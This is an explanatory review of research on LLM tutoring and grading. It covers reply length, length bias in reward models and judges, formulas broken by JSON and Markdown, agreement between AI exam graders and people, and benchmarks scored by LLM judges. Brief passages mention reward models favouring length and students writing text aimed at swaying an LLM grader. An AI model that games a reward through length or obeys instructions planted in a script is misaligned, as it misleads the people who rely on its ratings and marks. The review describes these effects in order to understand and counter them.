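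*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between university students and GPT-4o mini in a course on AI. These appear to be the same programming conversations that Lee and colleagues classified. Sharmin and colleagues used an LLM to find 1,718 moments when a student was still confused after an earlier reply, then looked at what the student wrote next. GPT-4o mini's replies at these moments averaged 442 words, more than three times the length of the long hint about the box.

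Each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next message, and with 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. By that estimate, the odds of understanding would be about half as high after a reply 300 words longer (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter.

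These figures don't prove that long replies confuse people, because a hard question tends to get a long answer and to leave the student confused whatever the answer says. Sharmin and colleagues also counted students as having understood if they moved on to a new topic without signs of confusion, although some of those students may have given up. More than half of the replies in that course were complete solutions, so a long reply may have been mostly code.

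The experiment by Li and colleagues, in which shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic, is firmer evidence, though only on that point.

Long replies also take longer to arrive. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 12 AI tutors and found that the time to return a complete reply ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. Students sent more messages to the faster tutors, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between reply time and number of messages. But much of the wait may come from a model's reasoning before it answers, and the tutors differed in other ways too, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of length itself.

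### Why models write so much

The raters whose choices shape a chatbot's training tend to prefer full solutions and longer replies. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that in 14 commonly used collections of ratings, the chosen replies were generally longer than the rejected ones. It also reports that ten reward models, which developers train to predict ratings, all scored GPT-4's answers lower as the answers became more concise.

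Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models with a reward based only on the length of the reply. This reproduced most of the improvement that came from training on ratings.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence usually deserves a higher rating than a brief, vague one. In tutoring, though, raters and students probably need different things. A rater who already understands friction can skim the long hint about the box and appreciate its completeness.

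LLMs that score other models' replies tend to favour length too, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, two general tests of chatbots, therefore correct for it. In simplified form, the correction starts by estimating

log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = q + b × (length of A − length of B)

where q is the part of the preference that length doesn't explain and b is the strength of the preference for length. It then drops the length term. Suppose q is −0.2 and the extra length of reply A adds 0.6. The judge prefers A with a probability of about 60%, but after the correction the figure is 45%, and B wins.

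This correction removes an unfair advantage, but it doesn't establish how long a hint should be. A corrected judge can still give full marks to a reply whose one useful question doesn't appear until the fourth paragraph.

### When a longer explanation helps

The theory behind keeping replies short also supports worked examples. Beginners who don't know how to solve a problem have to search for a method, which also fills working memory. The question about another force on the box, for example, won't help a student who has never heard of friction. If beginners first read a complete solution to a similar problem, they can concentrate on why each step follows.

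The conversations that Sharmin and colleagues studied lend this some support. Students showed understanding after 21.1% of replies that contained an analogy, a comparison or an example, compared with 11.2% of other replies. After accounting for length, the odds of students showing understanding were about twice as high when a reply contained such material, with a plausible range of 1.23 to 3.51 times. The estimate is imprecise because only 90 of the 1,718 replies did.

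A worked example is worth its length if the student needs every line. For the box problem, the tutor could use two sentences to show that a 10 kg sledge with a pull of 50 N and friction of 10 N accelerates at (50 − 10) / 10 = 4 m/s², and then ask the student to try the box again. A student who knows about friction but forgot to include it would do better with the short question.

Some systems let users choose between brief and detailed replies. This seems sensible, though a confused student may not know which would help. A tutor could also start with a short hint and offer an example only if the student is still stuck.

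### From the model to the screen

Even a short, well-chosen hint can become unreadable before it reaches the student. LLMs write formulas in LaTeX, a code in which most commands begin with a backslash, such as `\times` for × and `\frac{1}{2}` for ½. Syntax errors were rare in *TeXpert* (2025), a test of how well LLMs write LaTeX documents, and the formulas in a tutor's reply are usually much simpler. A garbled formula was therefore probably damaged after the model wrote it.

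Data transfer is often the first place this can happen. Many programs exchange text in JSON, a format in which the backslash has a different function. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines `\t` as a tab and `\n` as a line break, so a program has to write two backslashes to send a real one. Ordinary software does this automatically. But a developer may have the LLM write the JSON itself, for instance to keep the hint separate from a diagnosis that the student shouldn't see, and the model may omit the second backslash. Then `\times` arrives as a tab followed by "imes", and `\nu`, the code for the Greek letter ν, arrives as a line break followed by "u". If the reply contains `\sqrt`, the receiving program rejects all of it, because `\s` has no meaning in JSON.

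The text then usually goes through a processor for Markdown, a simple way to format text in which asterisks produce italics and a hyphen at the start of a line produces a bullet point. Under the rules of CommonMark, a standard version of Markdown, the processor removes a backslash before a punctuation mark. LaTeX uses `\(` and `\)` to mark the beginning and end of a formula, so only the brackets remain, and the next program no longer recognizes the formula.

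That next program turns the code into readable notation. Browsers need one because web pages can't display LaTeX by themselves, as *A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation* (2026) explains. Two common choices are MathJax and Khan Academy's KaTeX. They handle markers such as `\(` differently, so a formula that looks fine on one site may appear as raw code on another.

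Dollar signs also cause trouble, because they can mark either a price or a formula. MathJax's *TeX and LaTeX math delimiters* gives the example of a sentence with two prices, `$2.50` and `$2.00`. If single dollar signs marked formulas, the software would treat everything between the two signs as mathematics and run the words together without spaces. MathJax therefore ignores single dollar signs by default, but a developer may enable them as delimiters for a model that writes formulas that way.

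The recommended fix is to put a backslash before the dollar sign in each price. The forum thread *Why doesn't $ work?* describes a mathematics question site where this failed because Markdown removed the backslash before MathJax ran, so users had to type two. MathJax's *TeX and LaTeX in HTML documents* also recommends doubling the backslash in `\(` on systems that process backslashes themselves. A more reliable solution is to take the formulas out before the Markdown step and put them back afterwards.

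### Damage that students can and can't see

The table shows what some correct pieces of text can turn into.

| The model writes | Where it breaks | The student sees | Easy to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3 \times 4` | JSON | 3imes4 | Yes |
| `\(x^2 + 1\)` | Markdown | (x^2 + 1) | Yes |
| `20\% \times 50 = 10` | Markdown, then formula software | 20 | Perhaps |
| `E = h\nu` | JSON | E = hu | No |
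| `5*6*78` | Markdown | 5678, with the 6 in italics | No |
| `- 5 m/s` on its own line | Markdown | • 5 m/s | No |

In the third row, Markdown removes the backslash before the percent sign. LaTeX then treats the percent sign as the start of a comment, so the rest of the formula disappears.

When the damage is visible, the student knows that something went wrong and can ask again. The errors in the last three rows are worse because the result still looks like sensible mathematics or physics. The formula E = hν gives the energy of a particle of light from its frequency, ν. A student who sees E = hu may take u for a speed, as it is in many textbooks. The bullet point makes an object moving downwards at 5 m/s appear to be moving upwards. The product 5 × 6 × 78 is 2,340, but a student who sees 5678 has no way to recover the original expression.

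Copying text from one program to another can cause similar losses. If the 8 in 3 × 10⁸ m/s is no longer raised, light appears to travel at 3 × 108 m/s, slower than some aircraft. If 5 μm loses its μ, the length becomes a million times greater. A missing vector arrow is harder to spot. An equation in which two velocities add up to zero can describe cars driving in opposite directions at equal speed. Without the arrows, it appears to be about speeds, which add up to zero only if both cars are standing still.

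*Intelligent Tutors for Adult Learners* (2024) records a complaint that a tutoring system's hint box showed an answer in LaTeX code that was hard to understand. That complaint and the forum thread about dollar signs are individual reports, and it is unknown how often such faults occur in AI tutors.

### Testing the repairs

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs for the JSON problem. The researchers asked small models to solve advanced school mathematics problems and return the answers in JSON. With instructions that suggested LaTeX, Llama 3.1-8B produced valid JSON 47.4% of the time, and only 8.5% of its answers were both valid and correct. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 examine the failures and rewrite the instructions, which replaced LaTeX with plain text such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`. Valid output rose to 77.9%, and the share of answers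 that were both valid and correct rose to 39.0%.

Even the valid replies may have contained damaged formulas. The JSON standard treats `\t` as a tab, although Galeone and colleagues describe it as an error. A reply whose only fault was an unescaped `\times` would therefore pass the check. Software that forces a model to produce valid JSON would not prevent this fault either. In Galeone and colleagues' tests on simpler word problems, that software also made replies take between 3.6 and 8.2 times as long.

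Larger models also have format problems. GPT-4o solved about 96% of the word problems but wrapped its JSON in Markdown markers, so the receiving program couldn't read any of its answers. With rewritten instructions, 95% of its answers were both correct and readable. All the tested models date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

Plain text avoids backslashes but gives up proper notation, which isn't worth it for anything more complicated than a fraction. A tutor can keep the notation if the LLM writes only the reply and ordinary software puts it into JSON, since that software reliably doubles the backslashes. Developers can also send a set of awkward formulas through the whole system and compare what appears on the screen with what the model wrote. Checking only that the JSON is valid would miss errors such as E = hu.

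### Typed and spoken formulas

A tutor can also misread the notation a student types. Many students have never used LaTeX, so the feedback tool in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) accepts formulas as plain text, even though these can be ambiguous. For example, `1/2x` could mean half of x or 1 divided by 2x, which for x = 4 gives either 2 or 1/8.

A tutor that misinterprets an ambiguous expression will look for a mistake the student didn't make, and grading software may mark a correct answer wrong. The tutor can avoid this by displaying its interpretation as a stacked fraction and letting the student correct it, as aiPlato does with handwriting.

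Speech creates the same ambiguity. "One over x plus one" could mean 1/(x + 1) or 1/x + 1. When x = 1, the first is ½ and the second is 2. This affects students who talk to a tutor and blind students who use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. The screen reader can distinguish the two formulas only if the page stores their structure as well as their appearance. The student may hear nothing useful if the formula is a picture without a description, or "backslash frac" and a string of brackets if it is raw code.

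When the structure is available, the software can announce where a fraction starts and ends. This makes the meaning clear but the sentence longer, which is harder on listeners because they can't skim past praise or glance back at a formula as readers can. They have to remember the formula or play it again. Short hints therefore matter even more for these students, and the tutor can help by wording the formula so that it has only one meaning, such as "one divided by the whole of x plus one".

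## Grading students' work with AI

An AI tutor grades a student's work whenever it judges an answer right or wrong. Teachers also use LLMs to grade quizzes and exams, where a grading mistake can matter more because the mark may count towards a degree and the student may never see how the LLM arrived at it.

### From a page of work to a mark

Yu, Liu and colleagues built a typical AI grader for calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, and describe it in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026). Software cuts each scanned page into boxes, one for the working and one for the final answer. An LLM transcribes each box into LaTeX. The LLM then receives the transcription, the problem, a reference solution and a mark scheme, and returns a score and an explanation, which the system emails to the student. In the study, teaching assistants still set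 the official marks.

The transcription has to keep the student's mistakes. One student had written 3 + 2 = 6, and in one of three test runs GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, copied this as 3 + 2 = 5. The grader would then have had no error to find. Telling the model not to correct anything fixed this case, but Yu and colleagues still saw unwanted corrections in under 2% of samples. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) have the model read the photograph and apply the mark scheme in a single step, which had been more accurate in earlier tests.

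A mark scheme divides the credit among the steps. Suppose a 4 kg box starts from rest and is pulled with 20 N against 8 N of friction, and an exam question asks how fast it is moving after 2 seconds. The scheme might give one mark for the net force, 12 N, one for the acceleration, 3 m/s², and one for the speed, 3 × 2 = 6 m/s. A student who forgets friction gets a net force of 20 N, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a speed of 10 m/s. The answer is wrong, but the last two steps follow correctly from the wrong force. Many examiners would treat this as a carried-forward error and give two marks out of three.

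The written explanation can be wrong even when the score is reasonable. One calculus student set u = cos²t and wrote sin²t = 1 − u. GPT-4.1-mini marked this step invalid, citing the identity sin²t = 1 − cos²t, which shows that the step is valid. Instructing the model to avoid contradictions made such feedback rarer. Of the 301 students who answered a survey, about 60% found the feedback mostly or very accurate.

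### Checking a final answer

The simplest checker compares the student's text with a stored answer. If the stored answer is √2/2, it will reject 1/√2, although the two are equal. It will also reject 50 cm if the stored answer is 0.5 m. If the checker ignores units, it will still reject 50 cm and will also accept 0.5 cm, which is a hundred times too small.

A better checker converts the student's length and the stored one to metres before comparing them, and uses algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions is zero. Decimals also need a tolerance. Since 1/√2 is about 0.7071, an answer of 0.71 is off by 0.4%, so a checker will accept it with a 1% tolerance but not with a 0.1% tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the question. A student who takes g as 10 m/s² instead of 9.8 can end up 2% away from the stored answer without having made a mistake.

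Accepting every mathematically equal answer would be too generous. If the task is to factorize x² + 6x + 9, a student could copy out the question and still have an answer equal to (x + 3)². In their handwriting test, Nath and colleagues counted 47 solutions as faulty for ignoring the requested format and 146 for wrong units, but treated writing 16.0 cm instead of 16 cm as harmless.

An LLM can take the wording of the question into account, but it may misjudge whether two answers are equal. Levine and colleagues found that models sometimes rejected a rounded decimal because they had miscalculated the exact fraction it stood for. On another question, the mark scheme accepted either a vector or its negative because the problem hadn't fixed the sign. GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognize the negative, and 87% of its grading decisions were correct, compared with 95% for the cheaper GPT-5-mini.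 It seems safer to let ordinary software decide whether two answers are equal and use the LLM to judge whether the answer is in the form the question asked for.

### Judging a derivation or a proof

A false rule can produce a correct answer, for example to (−8) − (−5), so a grader has to read the working. The grader also needs the working to give credit for good steps when the final answer is wrong.

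*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) reports on a first-year exam at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. GPT-5 was generally unable to give marks for work that followed correctly from an earlier error. For example, when one student made a sign error and then reasoned correctly from the result, the teaching assistant gave two marks and GPT-5 gave one.

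Explicit rules for carried-forward errors may help AI graders. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 mark schemes that included such rules. The model could recognize the earlier error, though it sometimes applied the rule differently from the examiner. The grader can also label each step separately. Zhang and Graf used the label "conditionally correct" for a step that is right apart from any mistakes it inherits.

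Unusual methods are hard for an AI to grade because a mark scheme can't list them all. In Yu and colleagues' study, more than 20 reviewers checked 3,851 of the AI's evaluations and judged 80% fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the AI mostly erred by taking marks off valid methods that the scheme didn't mention and by being too lenient with answers that followed the familiar steps but contained faulty reasoning.

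To avoid penalising unusual methods, Yu and colleagues had the AI grade harder quizzes twice, once with a strict list of points and once with a scheme that rewarded any coherent argument, and kept the higher score. One student who summed a series correctly in untidy notation got 2 out of 3 from the strict scheme and 3 from the flexible one. Keeping the higher score brought the AI's marks closer to the teaching assistants' than either scheme alone. However, it can only raise marks, so it cannot correct undeserved credit.

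Proofs are even harder to grade, partly because teachers differ in how much justification they expect. Levine and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply asking an LLM to grade proofs by induction was generally unsuccessful. Results improved greatly when the model also had a mark scheme and similar proofs that people had already graded.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six model set-ups on only about 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam that included proof reasoning. Strict instructions, which demanded complete justification, made the models mark too harshly. With more generous instructions, the average error in Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, and the other five set-ups also improved. But the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34. (A correlation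 of 1 means that the two sets of marks rise exactly in step.) Gemini's generous marks were closer to the human marks on average but worse at separating strong students from weak ones. Even 0.58, the highest correlation any set-up achieved, is too low for deciding students' grades.

### Agreement on real exams

In the largest of the physics studies, Pathak and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten submissions (about 10,400 pages) twice. The submissions came from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university quantum mechanics exam. For the second round, the researchers clarified three mark schemes and told the model to work page by page and note the evidence for each mark. The model gave exactly the official mark on 63% of question parts in the first round and 70% in the second. The share of parts more than one point off fell from 13% to 7%. The improvement might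 be smaller on a new exam, because the researchers revised the instructions after studying disagreements on these same submissions.

The table shows the average difference from the official mark and, for the second round, the net amount by which the model's marks were too high. All figures are percentages of the marks available.

| Question type | Difference, first round | Difference, second round | Over-awarding, second round |
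|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 16.6 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Derivations | 11.4 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Diagrams | 10.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Numerical answers | 11.1 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Experimental data and graphs | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

GPT-5.5 was too generous on every type, most often because an answer contained plausible symbols, text or diagram features. It had the most difficulty with partial credit. When the examiner had given some but not all of the marks, the model matched the examiner's mark exactly only 33% of the time, even in the second round.

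Grading errors on separate parts of an exam partly cancel out in the total score. GPT-5.5 picked the same five of the 26 candidates for the Olympiad team as the examiners did, though it ranked them in a different order. In the quantum mechanics exam, it matched the course grades of 34 of the 40 students and was one step off for the other six. It was less accurate at the top of the ranking in the earlier Olympiad stage, where only seven of its top ten were in the examiners' top ten.

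The other studies differ in what they graded and how they measured agreement, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Work graded | Model | Agreement with people | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | 520 physics submissions | GPT-5.5 | Correlation of totals 0.93–0.96 | Too generous |
| Kortemeyer and colleagues | 342 calculus exams | GPT-5 | Correlation of totals about 0.92 | Slightly too generous |
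| Levine and colleagues | 600 photographed solutions | Gemini 3 Flash | 89–99% of mark-scheme items, depending on the question | Too generous |
| Yu and colleagues | 3,945 calculus answers | Mainly GPT-4.1-mini | 68–86% within one point, depending on the quiz | Too harsh |

In the last of these studies, some questions were worth only three or four points, so being within one point isn't a demanding standard. Sapkota and Murshed's experiment suggests that the direction of the errors depends on the instructions as well as the model. A teacher therefore can't assume that an AI grader will be lenient, and should first compare its marks with human marks on the course's own scripts.

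### When 90% agreement means little

When most answers are correct, an AI grader can agree with a teacher on a high percentage of them and still miss most of the mistakes. Suppose a teacher marks 90 answers right and 10 wrong. The AI grader catches only two of the wrong answers and also rejects two of the right ones. It agrees with the teacher on 90% of the answers (88 right and two wrong) but misses eight of the ten mistakes.

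Kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader marks an answer right. The teacher marks 90% right and the AI marks 96% right, so by chance they would both choose "right" 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the time and both choose "wrong" 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the time. That makes p_e = 0.868, and

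κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.24

which is poor. A grader that marked every answer right would also reach 90% agreement, with a kappa of 0. If half the answers were wrong and both graders marked half of them wrong, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

Zhang and Graf used kappa to measure how well two models agreed with a human expert on 70 steps of worked multiplications. Kappa was 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for the reasoning model o1. The expert checked labels that the models had already produced, which may have raised both figures.

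Kappa suits right-or-wrong decisions. If the teacher gives an 8, its basic form counts a 7 and a 2 from the AI as equally wrong, so researchers usually report correlations for exam totals. But an AI that gave every student five marks more than the teacher did would still correlate perfectly with the teacher, so the average difference between their marks matters too.

### How much human graders disagree

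Human marks are an imperfect standard for judging AI graders. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, two experts independently graded 65 answers and gave exactly the same mark to only 32.3% of them. Good AI graders matched the marks the experts later agreed on about as well as the experts had first matched each other, or slightly better. This comparison slightly favours the AI because the agreed marks should contain fewer errors than one expert's initial marks.

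In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) looked at where graders disagree. Four physics instructors graded 20 exam answers about a stone thrown from a library roof. For the first ten, they rated six broad skills on a scale from "no attempt" to "mastery". Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on very good and very bad answers but only 0.28 on middling ones. They gave one middling answer totals from 9 to 14. Adding GPT-4o as a fifth grader hardly changed these figures.

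For the other ten answers, the instructors used a checklist of specific steps, and agreement on middling work was 0.89. The improvement is uncertain because these were different answers and the first set included only three middling ones. But more specific criteria also helped GPT-5.5. One of the original Olympiad mark schemes offered half a point for a graph of the "correct shape", and the model gave it to curves that bent the wrong way. Once the scheme described the curvature, the model stopped doing this in the cases the researchers had identified. On a quantum mechanics question, replacing broad criteria with five specific items raised exact agreement from 15% of answers to 45%.

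### Different marks for the same work

An LLM that grades the same answer twice may give it different marks. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer four times under each setting. Its marks were most erratic when the instructions included one example of a full-mark answer. In one of these settings, GPT-4o gave a weak answer an average of 15.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs, whereas the instructors' average was 6.75. Without the example, its marks were usually steadier and closer to the instructors'.

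Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, but some reasoning models don't have that setting. Yu and colleagues ran one such model, o3-mini, three times on difficult answers and kept the run whose score was closest to the average. If exactly one of the three runs gave full marks, they flagged the answer for a person to review.

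Repeated runs can also produce the same doubtful mark. In one of Tang and colleagues' settings, GPT-4o awarded an answer 20 points in all four runs, while the instructors awarded it 18 on average.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

A school can accept an AI grader's high-confidence marks and have people grade the rest. This requires a measure of confidence that can be calculated without knowing the correct mark.

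Kortemeyer and colleagues compared each of GPT-5's marks on the calculus exam with what the student's other results would predict. They estimated the chance that a student would earn a given mark as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the item and a is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. The risk of accepting the AI's mark s, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then |s − p|. For a fairly strong student with θ = 1, on an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5, p is about 0.82. If the AI awards the mark, the risk is 0.18. If it refuses, the risk is 0.82, and a person should look.

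The table shows what happened at two settings. R² is the square of the correlation between AI and human totals.

| Rule for accepting the AI's mark | Share left for people | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 0.85 |
| Risk of 0.3 or less | 19% | 0.89 |
| Risk of 0.2 or less, and the AI gave some credit | About 70% | 0.95 |

Making the marks good enough for a high-stakes exam therefore removed most of the saving in labour. An earlier study of a thermodynamics exam with 252 students, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024), found a similar trade-off with older models. R² was 0.91 when the AI graded half the items and 0.96 when it graded a fifth.

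The looser rule can also be unfair to weaker students. For a student with θ = −1, the same formula gives p ≈ 0.18. If this student solves the item and the AI wrongly gives no credit, the risk is only 0.18 because the student was predicted to fail, so the system accepts the error. A stronger student with the same correct answer would get a human check. The stricter rule avoids this by sending every answer that received no credit to a person.

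Pathak and colleagues had GPT-5.5 report its own confidence. In the final Olympiad stage, accepting every mark it reported as confident would have left 174 of 1,898 parts (9%) for people to check. In 87 of the 1,724 accepted parts (5%), the model's mark differed from the official one by more than one point. The whole set contained roughly 150 disagreements of that size, so checking only the doubtful parts would have caught about 40% of them. Examiners would also need to check a random sample of the confident marks, or at least every script near a grade boundary.

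### Unequal treatment and attempts to sway the grader

An average can hide unfairness between groups. If a grader gives half the class one point too many and the other half one point too few, its average error is zero. A fair test compares students whose work deserves the same mark and checks whether the AI's errors differ by first language, disability or school background. Most of the results above are for whole classes, so they can't rule out such differences.

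Kortemeyer and Nöhl report that software sometimes mistook German speakers' handwritten 1s and 4s for 7s and 9s. They also found that uncertainty was concentrated more in particular students than in particular questions, perhaps because of unclear handwriting. Such errors don't average out over an exam, because the same student loses marks repeatedly. It would help to let students correct the transcription, as aiPlato does, and to give them an easy way to request a human regrade.

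A student may also write something intended to influence the grader instead of answering the question. An LLM receives the student's text along with the teacher's instructions and may not distinguish between them. Less blatantly, a student can fill the page with the right vocabulary and formulas, which would tend to earn marks given the leniency that Yu and colleagues and Pathak and colleagues observed. Developers can tell the model to treat everything in the script as work to be graded and to cite the line that earns each mark. A person checking the result should read the script as well as the AI's comments, since a model that misgrades an answer for these reasons will probably still produce a convincing justification.

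## Scoring AI tutors with other AI models

A developer who rewrites a tutor's instructions needs to know whether the change improved the tutor. Testing what students learn takes time and people. *StudentBench* measured what 2,383 participants learned from 13 AI tutors and ran for two months. Khan Academy's experiments on live users need a week or two to show a difference, so Udeshi and colleagues first try changes on stored conversations.

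Most published comparisons use a benchmark, a fixed set of tutoring situations that every model has to handle. LLMs make benchmarks cheap to run because an LLM judge can rate the replies in place of a teacher, and a simulated student (an LLM playing a learner) can answer them in place of a child. Sometimes one model plays every role, as in *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025), where GPT-4o played the teacher, the student and a "dean" who monitored the conversation.

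### What the main benchmarks measure

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematics tutoring into seven tasks. Some have a definite answer, such as solving a word problem or finding a student's first wrong step. There is no single correct way to reply to a student, so the researchers trained a small model to recognize good teaching and had it choose between each LLM's reply and a human teacher's. On a separate test, this model preferred expert teachers' replies to novices' 84% of the time, while general LLMs acting as judges did so less than 70% of the time.

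Among the models tested, all from 2024, mathematical skill was a poor predictor of how well a model replied. Qwen2.5-Math solved 88% of the word problems, but its replies beat the teachers' only 6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, solved 60%, and its replies beat the teachers' 64% of the time, as often as those of Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro. The judge's scores seem to reflect the form of good teaching, such as a question or a hint, more reliably than its content. In longer dialogues, LearnLM won 66% of the time and Llama 45%.

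Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, had experts write separate pass-or-fail criteria for each of 1,490 examples in mathematics, science and computing. Claude Sonnet 4 decides which criteria a reply meets, and

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

Important criteria are worth 5 points, minor ones 1, and serious faults −5. Suppose a hint about the box on the floor earns 5 points for pointing to friction, 5 for asking a question and 1 for encouragement, but loses 5 for revealing the acceleration. A reply that does all four scores (5 + 5 + 1 − 5) / 11, or about 55%.

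Muse Spark leads Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. The leaderboard doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Scores are low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored under 50%, so the scores don't measure how often a tutor fails with ordinary questions. Newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 53.0%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.7%.

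The BEA 2025 shared task was a contest between programs that assess AI tutors' replies, so its rankings don't compare the tutors themselves. The programs judged whether a reply identified the student's mistake, located it, offered guidance and gave the student something to do next. Some entries also tried to identify which tutor had written the reply (*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, 2025).

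*From Solver to Tutor*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests whether a model can continue a mathematics lesson for pupils up to grade 8. Each situation calls for one or two of six teaching moves: challenging, explaining, demonstrating, setting practice, questioning and giving feedback. A judge compares the model's reply with the one in the original lesson. LLMs wrote those lessons from plans that people had checked, so the comparison is with another model's reply, not a teacher's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, got the highest overall rating, 87.1 out of 100.

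Benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same tutor. SocraticLM is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in tutoring. In *MathTutorBench*, that training raised the model's win rate against teachers from 6% to 39%. In *From Solver to Tutor*, SocraticLM's overall rating was 21.2, only slightly above the original model's 21.0.

A benchmark can also reward a single tutoring habit too much. TutorMoments, from the research institute Ai2, guards against this with moments from real tutoring sessions. Half call for supporting the student and half for pushing them to think harder, so a tutor that always does the same thing can't score well.

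### The same dialogues, 42% or 81%

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much a tutor's success depends on the scoring method. The study used more than 5,000 dialogues and five small open-weight tutors with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini played a student with a particular misconception. After up to five exchanges with the tutor, the student got a new problem on the same idea, and the tutoring counted as successful if the student solved it. The researchers then scored the same 2,250 dialogues in several ways.

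| Scoring method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the stored answer | 42.1% |
| Right number, within a tolerance | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as judge | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 81.3% |

Switching from exact matching to GPT-5-mini as the judge raised scores by 39 percentage points. Under that judge, the best and worst of the five tutors were less than 7 points apart, as were the best and worst of the five teaching strategies the researchers tried.

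Exact matching failed 949 dialogues that GPT-5-mini passed. In 222 of them, the student had the right number in a form that exact matching didn't recognize. In the other 727, the number check failed too, and the judge gave credit for a paraphrased answer or sound reasoning. Suppose the new problem is 4x + 3 = 31 and the student writes, "Subtract 3, then divide by 4, so x = 6." The method is right, but x is 7. GPT-5-mini's instructions allow it to pass this answer because the student understands the concept despite the arithmetic slip. That standard might suit a teacher who wants to know whether a misconception has gone, but not one who wants to know whether the student can now solve such equations.

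Lee, Woo and colleagues consider exact matching too strict for tutoring. They include it to show what happens when researchers use a scoring rule from ordinary mathematics tests. They recommend reporting human ratings alongside at least two automatic scores.

The three judges, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, agreed closely (kappa 0.85), so one lenient judge can't explain the high figures. Three people also rated 200 of the dialogues, and each judge's kappa with their majority verdict was between 0.74 and 0.91. The people agreed less with one another; their average kappa was just over 0.5. However, GPT-5.4 had helped to select these dialogues for quality, so they aren't a random sample.

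### Why agreement doesn't show learning

The judges and the human raters all read the same transcripts, in which GPT-5-mini played a student with a misconception. Without that role, the model solved 98.1% of the new problems. When told to hold the misconception, it solved 6.6% without tutoring and 81.3% after tutoring. The tutor therefore had hardly anything to teach it, and the tutoring changed how long it stayed in the role. Its instructions said it could gradually show understanding if the tutor was effective, so the result depended on GPT-5-mini's own criteria for effective tutoring.

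Agreement among judges makes a score repeatable, but the judges are agreeing about what the simulated student wrote. Their agreement can't show whether a 12-year-old would have understood the same explanation or remembered it a week later.

### Detecting, diagnosing and using a diagnosis

Lee, Woo and colleagues also tested whether the five tutors could detect wrong answers and diagnose the misconceptions behind them. Mistral-7B was the best at detection on a mixture of right and wrong answers but the worst at diagnosis, picking the correct misconception from a list of 55 at most 25.5% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B was only average at detection but reached 54.5% in diagnosis. A benchmark that tests only detection could therefore favour a tutor that is poor at diagnosing misconceptions.

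The detection scores also depended on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. Every student answer in the sample from the BEA shared task is wrong. Giving Qwen-2.5-7B the whole conversation instead of just the last answer raised its accuracy on that sample from 55% to 86%, but cut its accuracy on the mix of correct and incorrect answers from 51% to 32%. All five models showed this pattern, because the added context made them more likely to label any answer wrong. A tutor built on such a model would score well on the BEA sample but reject a lot of correct work.

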